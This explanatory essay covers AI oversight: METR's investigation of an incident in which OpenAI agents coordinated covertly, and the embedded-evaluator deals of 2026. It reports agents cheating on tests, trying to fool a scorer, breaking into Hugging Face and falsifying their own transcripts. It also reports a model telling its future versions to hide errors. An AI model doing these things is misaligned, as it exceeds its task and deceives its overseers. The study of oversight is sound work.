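The investigation of the Hugging Face attack put several of these ideas into practice. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used.

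Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and usually the agents assigned these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them for getting a flag the wrong way. OpenAI had apparently never set up such a check. Hundreds of agents worked on fooling the scorer anyway, and some broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how it worked.

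This account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt joined them under contract. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether the agents tried to hide what they did. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

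OpenAI planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and got about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

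During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they tested how much they were missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to trace each to the agent that wrote it. For the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they found only three of the writers in their transcripts. OpenAI's staff repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

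OpenAI then invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August, after collecting nearly 1,200 transcripts with a simple search they could understand. This time they matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection, though a few matches were likely rather than certain. If the transcripts had covered just 95% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have had at most one unmatched message only about 4% of the time. This method works well for outsiders, who can't search the company's computers but can check a sample of one set of records against another.

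The third visit changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. During that visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. They would have missed this if they had published after the original two days. They found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These cases were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

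### Using AI to read about AI

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take about 65,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or more than 30 working years for one person. So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked selected passages themselves.

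One of the AI readers missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

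The model that read the transcripts was also one of the two that took part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of it lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. A future investigation could give a sample of the same transcripts to models from two other companies and see where the summaries disagree. That might expose OpenAI's raw reasoning traces to rivals, unless their models ran on machines OpenAI controlled.

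### What the investigators concluded and could not check

They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began soon joined it. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

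These findings are mostly about the agents, because that is what the seven questions covered. The investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, so they couldn't judge whether the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring were right. They also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. METR had proposed both topics for a full investigation. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

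OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out two things: its agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators had no access to the main model involved, even to ask it questions, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had removed anything from the transcripts, although they noticed no sign of removals.

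The editing terms were stricter than the ones SecureBio describes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. In return, METR could put a statement at the top of the report about whether important information was missing. The statement says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers can't verify this, but METR would damage its reputation by signing a false statement.

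METR needs companies to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues admit that while drafting and negotiating redactions, they considered whether a harsh experience would discourage other developers from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgments. They stand by their conclusions. I think most readers would agree that the admission makes them more believable, but it also shows a pressure that giving outsiders a secure room to work in can't remove.

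OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the outside reviewers back twice, since more data could only make the embarrassing parts clearer. But it could have stopped after two days, and the public report would then have been based on less than half of the evidence.

### Looking before anything goes wrong

Earlier in 2026, METR had tried inspecting AI companies without waiting for an incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined the companies' most capable internal models, including their reasoning traces, and received private information about how staff used the models. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could deliberately cause serious harm, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity.

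The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR also studied how well the companies monitored their agents, so its work was closer to a company audit than the Hugging Face investigation was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the use of non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This let a company give METR sensitive material before deciding how much of it the public would see.

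The warning looks well founded after July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves for days on an unapproved message board. But the inspection period ended in March, and the earliest message board OpenAI has described appeared in May. METR listed a second exercise for August to October in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. With visits that far apart, a developer could train a new model, use it internally and discover a serious problem before the inspectors returned.

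## What did the embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026 give and withhold?

An evaluator who works inside a company for months has a better chance than an occasional visitor of seeing a problem as it develops. On 12 September 2026, four weeks after METR's investigators finished their last visit to OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. One of his three proposals was that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether models did what their developers intended.

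Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do this too. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the wider call to slow down. He said a company that isn't confident in its product's safety shouldn't release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That is good advice for a company that knows its product is dangerous, but evaluators matter more when a company wrongly believes its product is safe.

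### Which employee?

"Employee-like" is a vague term, since a new sales recruit and the head of safety research are both employees. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposed a stricter meaning. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR and Transluce, two of the groups that OpenAI would choose in November, also signed in a personal capacity.

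The letter sets five conditions. The evaluators must be independent, meaning that AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and don't tie their payment to their findings. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.

Evaluators should also be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to talk to the company's board without going through management. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. It must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions by suing them or leaving them without funding.

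The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. This includes systems, data, tools, rooms and candid one-to-one conversations with staff, with an exception for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. The condition is demanding but easy to check, because one could compare the evaluator's access with that of the employee who assesses the same risk for the company.

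*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wanted such access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, and did so shortly before release. By then the company's own staff may have been using earlier versions for months. Much of the risk also depends on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

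Training records can answer questions that testing can't. Suppose a model lets its operators switch it off in every test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, as saying that only access to such records can show whether the developer trained the model to do well on this kind of test. If it did, the good result is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

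### Anthropic starts with a consultancy

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the same day as the Forum's letter: Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's". Embedded evaluators would watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. They could then verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments.

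Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from governments, The Straits Times reports. Direct payment doesn't break the Forum's rules as long as Accenture gets the same fee for a bad report as for a good one. The rule against other significant business is harder to satisfy. The two companies formed a partnership in 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients, so Accenture has commercial reasons to want those models to look safe.

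The partnership isn't exclusive, and Accenture expects to evaluate other developers. Having several clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would also give its consultants knowledge of rival developers' secrets, which is what developers fear most from evaluators. Accenture could assign a separate team to each developer, but then no team could point out that one developer had solved a problem another still had.

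Anthropic also talked to METR about METR taking part with its own funding. The Straits Times reports that some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence because it has links to Anthropic investors and employees. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. It does accept model access and free usage from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

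METR's staff got access in October. Anthropic had listed the subjects its employees should not discuss, so an engineer there can assume she may talk to METR about anything else. OpenAI later did the opposite with Apollo by approving a list of people.

By early December, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, it describes five things he wants from AI legislation and steps Anthropic has already taken towards them.

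### OpenAI's four assessors and their different jobs

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. What each assessor gets varies with the job, but it may include model checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with researchers and engineers. This is far more than a customer sees. According to Boise State Public Radio, Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

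Apollo's job is to find out whether OpenAI's models engage in subversion, meaning that they secretly undermine the company's control over them or over later models. In a recent example, during its training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide mistakes and misaligned behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

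METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the part of training that rewards some outputs and penalises others. Within that run, METR can decide what to investigate first, design its own experiments and sample checkpoints. It can also search and read records of what the model did in training and tests, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

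This is less than METR wanted. In October it had proposed a method for working out the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. METR wrote that its researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the actual assessment would be "less expansive".

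Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI runs on its models' alignment during post-training and look for gaps in them. It will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce could well notice that a test is missing because nobody at OpenAI thought of the danger. But to discover that OpenAI ran a test and dropped it because the results were embarrassing, it might need a document or a person that OpenAI hasn't approved.

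Goodfire, an interpretability research company, studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its staff will monitor training runs, help fix unwanted behaviour and publish some of what they learn. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks this looks much like contract work. Such work could easily make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of a check, because a contractor helps the people she would otherwise have to report on.

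OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in the same blog. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. This counts in favour of its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has an unusually large conflict of interest.

### Six people for four months

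Apollo's terms are the best known of the four. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. That is about 500 working days in total if all six work full time. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a combined 18 working days at OpenAI's offices.

The team will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models didn't attempt it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and a second on the other three claims.

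Suppose Apollo's researchers begin to suspect in the sixth week that OpenAI's training rewards a model for hiding its errors. The terms they accepted determine what they can find out and what they can tell the public.

In many of the agreements, OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team, Mother Jones reports, which gives it some control over the work before it starts. Some vetting is reasonable, since a developer has to keep out spies and people who are about to join a rival. But a company could also use this power to exclude its most persistent critic. The evaluator still decides whom to propose, and Apollo's right to explain its working conditions should let it mention that OpenAI had rejected someone, though it might not want to if the researcher would rather keep the matter private.

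The agreement also limits the scope to the four claims, certain models and certain periods. The suspicion about hidden errors falls under the claim on training incentives, so Apollo can pursue it. But if the researchers noticed that the model had become good at flattering users, they might not be allowed to investigate. Apollo decides how to answer the questions that OpenAI chooses. Each report will list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess, so the public will learn about some of the gaps, but the list can't include questions that never occurred to the researchers because they saw nothing to suggest them.

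Next, the team needs records, and OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code and data, the results of reinforcement learning runs with their rewards and any available reasoning traces, and the means to query intermediate checkpoints. The researchers could look for cases where the model noticed an error but didn't report it, and check whether it received a higher reward than when it reported one. This is a good test of the suspicion, and someone who could only query the finished model couldn't run it.

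According to UA.News, OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it looks bad. But the same file can be both embarrassing and useful to rivals. For example, the program that calculates rewards may be one of OpenAI's most valuable secrets and also the only proof that the training went wrong. If OpenAI withheld it, Apollo could report that it was missing but would have trouble proving why.

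### The engineer who isn't on the list

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Suppose 200 people work on the model, and five of them know that the training rewards hidden errors. If OpenAI approves 20 interviewees at random, there is about a 41% chance that they include at least one of those five. But OpenAI won't choose at random. Apollo's chances are much better if OpenAI approves the people who know most about rewards, but if OpenAI wants to hide the problem, it can leave all five out.

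One of the five might approach Apollo herself, but if she isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so she may decide that the conversation isn't worth the risk. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the list. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. But if the engineer is too afraid to come forward, Apollo won't ask to speak to her and will have no refusal to report.

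Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, which staff use for daily work. She asked people to imagine being an employee without Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

Those Slack messages could matter a great deal to Apollo's suspicion. The reward records might show that the model learned to hide errors, but a message from June might show that an engineer had pointed this out and a manager had told him to wait until after the launch. An interview in December is a poor substitute, because people forget and have time to prepare their answers. OpenAI has reasons to refuse, since Slack also contains private matters and secrets unrelated to subversion. It could reduce that problem by searching for particular terms on Apollo's behalf and removing unrelated messages,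 but Apollo would then depend on OpenAI to run the search honestly.

### What reaches the public

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team knew about the problem in June. Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. Either OpenAI has to attest to it or Apollo has to establish it independently. The training records might prove that the model received the rewards, but they probably won't show who knew about them. So Apollo would need the leadership's cooperation to publish the finding that would embarrass the leadership most.

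There is a case for this rule, since engineers can be wrong and one person's account of a meeting may be unfair to the others there. The rule also lets staff talk without worrying that a careless remark will appear in a report. Apollo can disclose a refusal to attest, but how much readers learn from that depends on how often OpenAI refuses. One refusal in ten requests would make readers wonder about that request, but they could infer very little if OpenAI refused all ten as a matter of policy.

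OpenAI then reads the draft. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it dislikes it, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. For example, Apollo could conclude that training rewarded hidden errors and add a notice that most of the evidence was removed at OpenAI's request. Readers would know what OpenAI had asked Apollo to leave out, but they would have to decide how far to trust Apollo without seeing it.

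Apollo got better terms from OpenAI than evaluators had a few months earlier, because OpenAI gave up the power to conceal that it had withheld information. In June, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. In a pilot over the summer, METR and Redwood Research accepted stricter terms, under which they could publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

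It matters a good deal who decides when Apollo thinks a redaction goes too far. OpenAI has promised not to remove unfavourable findings, but if it makes the final decision, it could still remove them by interpreting "confidential" broadly. An outside expert with permission to see the disputed passage could settle the matter in a day or two without revealing the passage to anyone else.

Slow reviews can do as much damage as heavy ones. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by early December its newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI took three months to review a report, its customers might have stopped using the model by the time the report came out. Readers could still learn something about how OpenAI trains its models, but too late to influence that model's release.

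Career plans can bias the work too. A researcher on a six-person team may hope that OpenAI will hire her, and she will know which managers her report will upset. If a cooling-off period kept her from joining OpenAI for a year, and not only its rivals, she would have less to gain from being agreeable.

### The agreements against the Forum's conditions

The scores below are judgements based on the published terms and accounts of them. The scores for the Accenture partnership mostly concern promises, because Anthropic said at the start that many details were still undecided.

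| Forum's condition | OpenAI's four agreements | Anthropic's partnership with Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mixed. METR takes no payment, but Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Weak. Anthropic pays Accenture and has other business with it |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Mostly met. Four organisations do different work | Partly met. The partnership isn't exclusive, and METR also has access |
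| Transparency | Partly met. Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain the limits, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence | Undecided. Anthropic said there was no standard for reporting |
| Protection from retaliation | Weak. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, but can choose other assessors next time | Weak. Anthropic controls the money |
| Access of a senior risk assessor | Not met. OpenAI restricts people, models and periods, and gives no access to Slack | Promised, but still undefined when the partnership began |

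OpenAI scores best on the number of evaluators, but because it divides the work among four groups, no group sees everything. Apollo might find a suspicious pattern in the rewards while METR finds odd alerts in the monitoring records of another run, and each might dismiss its own finding as minor. The Forum wants evaluators to be able to share how their conclusions differ, which would be most valuable while they are still investigating.

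Its weakest score is for access, and this affects the rest, because even an evaluator with complete editorial freedom can't publish what it never saw. Transparency helps a little, because an evaluator that can describe its restrictions can warn readers that a clean report doesn't prove nothing is wrong.

### The dispute over employee-level access

Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, thinks embedded auditing will fail if companies hire auditors for a specific job instead of giving them an employee's access. The Hugging Face investigation supports his view. Its seven agreed questions left out the unapproved message boards that OpenAI's agents had used since May, and an evaluator working in the office in June might have heard about them. But a specific job has advantages too. Apollo has four clear claims to test in four months, and a team that could look at anything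 might spend that time getting oriented. OpenAI could get some of the benefits of both approaches by letting the six researchers spend one day a week on whatever worries them.

Von Arx's main objection is that the assessors have too little contact with employees, who she says tell outside researchers what they have missed. She thinks the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI's announcement does offer discussions with staff, but only according to what each evaluation needs, and OpenAI has to judge that need before anyone knows what the evaluation will find.

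Mother Jones argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI wouldn't have the final say over so much of the work or set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The different terms seem less objectionable than the final say, because the assessors need different access. Goodfire needs to look inside a model during training, while Transluce needs to know which tests OpenAI runs. OpenAI could still have offered all four assessors the same minimum rights to interview staff, disclose refusals and publish.

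Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work without being forced to, but says that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise. This looks to him like a retreat, though he hopes that OpenAI will use the pilot to move toward something better.

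OpenAI answers its critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and to share what it learns so that the industry can work out good practices. Anthropic had also said in September that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, which supports OpenAI's explanation.

But the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months before OpenAI's announcement. The industry hadn't agreed to them, and OpenAI was free to reject some as too risky, but it could have said which ones and why. A lack of standards also can't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September and the company delivered something narrower in November. He may have spoken before asking the people responsible for security what was possible.

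Starting small is reasonable for a company letting outsiders this far in for the first time. The promise to deepen access would be easier to believe if it came with dates. For example, OpenAI could say that after two months without a leak, Apollo may interview anyone who works on training, and that after four months it may request searches of Slack. Outsiders could then tell whether OpenAI had kept its word.

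### Apollo complains about its access

In early December, the disagreement shifted from the general terms to Apollo's own work. Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had limited the assessment to one part of a single model's training. A member of OpenAI's technical staff replied that this part was the complete training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next, according to the Arabic news site El Badil (2026).

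Both statements could be true. A model is trained in several stages, so a complete run of one stage is only part of its training. Such a run might contain millions of examples, more than six people could examine in four months. But if GPT-Next had learned to hide its errors during another stage, or if only an earlier model had learned to do so, Apollo could study the whole run and find no evidence of it.

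Nightingale sided with Apollo and warned in a memo that Apollo might not reach a definitive conclusion with this access. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, replied on 3 December that the company was committed to safety. Transluce had already said that it had less access than an employee.

Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, and it used that right. Under a strict non-disclosure agreement, the public might have learned of those limits only from the final report, or not at all. Apollo's disclosure gave OpenAI's critics something specific to argue about while there was still time to widen the access. Apollo calls these rights essential to the pilot, but they don't oblige OpenAI to grant more access.

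When OpenAI announced the agreements, none of the assessors had reported yet. Goodfire plans to publish findings as it works, and METR and Transluce still have assessments to finish. Apollo didn't say when its four months would begin. If they began on the day of the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. Apollo may then have to report that it couldn't determine whether training rewarded subversion. If so, readers will need to know whether the evidence was ambiguous or OpenAI withheld some of it, and Apollo's terms allow it to tell them.

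## Do auditors report honestly when the audited company pays and sets the scope?

Apollo's right to explain its limits helps readers only if its researchers report honestly on the rest. Evaluators depend on developers for access and often for money, so they have reasons to report leniently. Outsiders rarely repeat their tests, so it is hard to tell whether they do. In India, economists repeated the work of pollution auditors and then changed who chose and paid the auditors.

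### Readings just under the limit

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and waste water, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original rules, the factory chose and paid the auditor. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away its licence for false reports.

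These safeguards achieved little, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Factories that hired their own auditors reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have made the measurements they reported.

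To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The limit for fine dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of factories were within this limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

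An auditor inventing a reading has good reason to choose 140, since it is legal but not so good that an inspector would question it. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because the auditors found it cheaper to write down a safe number than to take a real measurement.

### The same auditors on different terms

The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to this kind of audit around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers, working with the regulator, randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years. The others kept hiring auditors as before.

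Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever the report said. The college engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen. In the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

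Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories where the new terms applied, so the change didn't come from better auditors taking over the work. Some cheating continued. For chimney dust, auditors still reported 39% of readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

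About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Those under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Its exact size is uncertain because a few very dirty factories in the other group strongly influenced the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell by almost half, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

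The dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This was because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% where a factory was at more than ten times the limit. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from a truthful report. An honest evaluation of an AI model would probably work the same way, changing the developer's behaviour only where a bad result would have consequences for the developer.

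### Why the parts need each other

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks do little if factories keep choosing their auditors, because a lenient auditor still attracts more clients. And if nobody repeats the readings, an assigned auditor can take a bribe, or skip the measurements and keep the higher fee.

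Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution under the new system was falling during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonus began. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, so another change at the same time might have caused the jump.

They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor, without input from auditors or officials, and that factories still pay for their audits but at a fixed price. This means they can no longer shop around for a friendly auditor.

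The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors too.

### Bias without lying

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most financial auditors who go easy on a client don't realise they are doing it, unlike an auditor who writes down 140 without taking a sample. People seek out evidence for the conclusion they want, as groups did in the experiments on dissent, and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it. An auditor's job is also to approve other people's numbers, and people are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves.

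Moore and colleagues describe how this can get worse over several years. In the first year, an auditor lets through an accounting practice that is barely acceptable. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves something that clearly breaks the rules, and by the fourth, the auditor and the client are both covering it up. Moore and colleagues suggest that this partly explains how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen had an internal group to uphold its standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron.

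Moore and colleagues identify three arrangements that encourage such bias: clients can dismiss their auditors, auditors hope for jobs with clients, and audit firms sell clients other services. By 1999 these services brought in 66% of the big accounting firms' revenue. The evidence that the money made audits worse is disputed, and they acknowledge that the evidence on dismissals is only indirect. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson replied that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data first. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

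In a later experiment, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010) found that people affiliated with an interested party leaned towards its side even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched what they said in public, which supports the claim that people believe their own biased judgements.

Unconscious bias matters a great deal for AI evaluators because their work depends on judgement. Suppose a model tells its user that it ran a test when it hadn't. Evaluators could reasonably call this either deception or a mistake. An evaluator who has worked beside the model's developers for three months may lean towards "mistake" without noticing. Threatening to punish dishonesty wouldn't help much, because she would think she was being honest.

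### When the client can go elsewhere

Whether competition punishes bad work depends on what the paying customer wants. Companies that sell bonds usually pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay, and they want high ratings. Moody's and S&P long dominated the rating business, until Fitch became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also predicted defaults less accurately and moved less closely with the interest rates that investors demanded.

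One explanation is that bond issuers could now threaten to switch to a friendlier agency. Another is that Fitch grew fastest in industries whose ratings were changing for other reasons. In 2015, Bae, Kang and Wang accounted for differences between industries and found no clear effect of Fitch's market share.

Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct test of the role of payment, which compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

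Auditors also inspect working conditions at factories that supply Western brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid instead of the brand, when they had visited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience or consisted only of men. These are correlations, and a brand might be more willing to pay for audits of factories it already distrusts. Still, the findings suggest that an auditor can miss problems through friendliness or lack of skill, so choosing an evaluator for independence alone would be a mistake.

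### Audits as comfort

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the sociologist and accountant Michael Power criticized auditing more broadly, arguing that it was often a ritual that reassured outsiders but gave them little information about the quality of the work. During the 1980s and 1990s, Britain began to audit hospitals, universities and much else as well as company accounts. Auditors couldn't examine all of a hospital's work, so they examined its systems for checking that work. Hospitals and universities then learned to produce the records that auditors wanted. When an audit missed a scandal, people usually demanded more audits.

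Gujarat's original audit system fits this description almost exactly. The regulator assumed the reports were inaccurate and hardly used them. Industry went to court to end the audits, complaining that the regulator didn't follow up on them, but it lost, and most factories kept filing reports.

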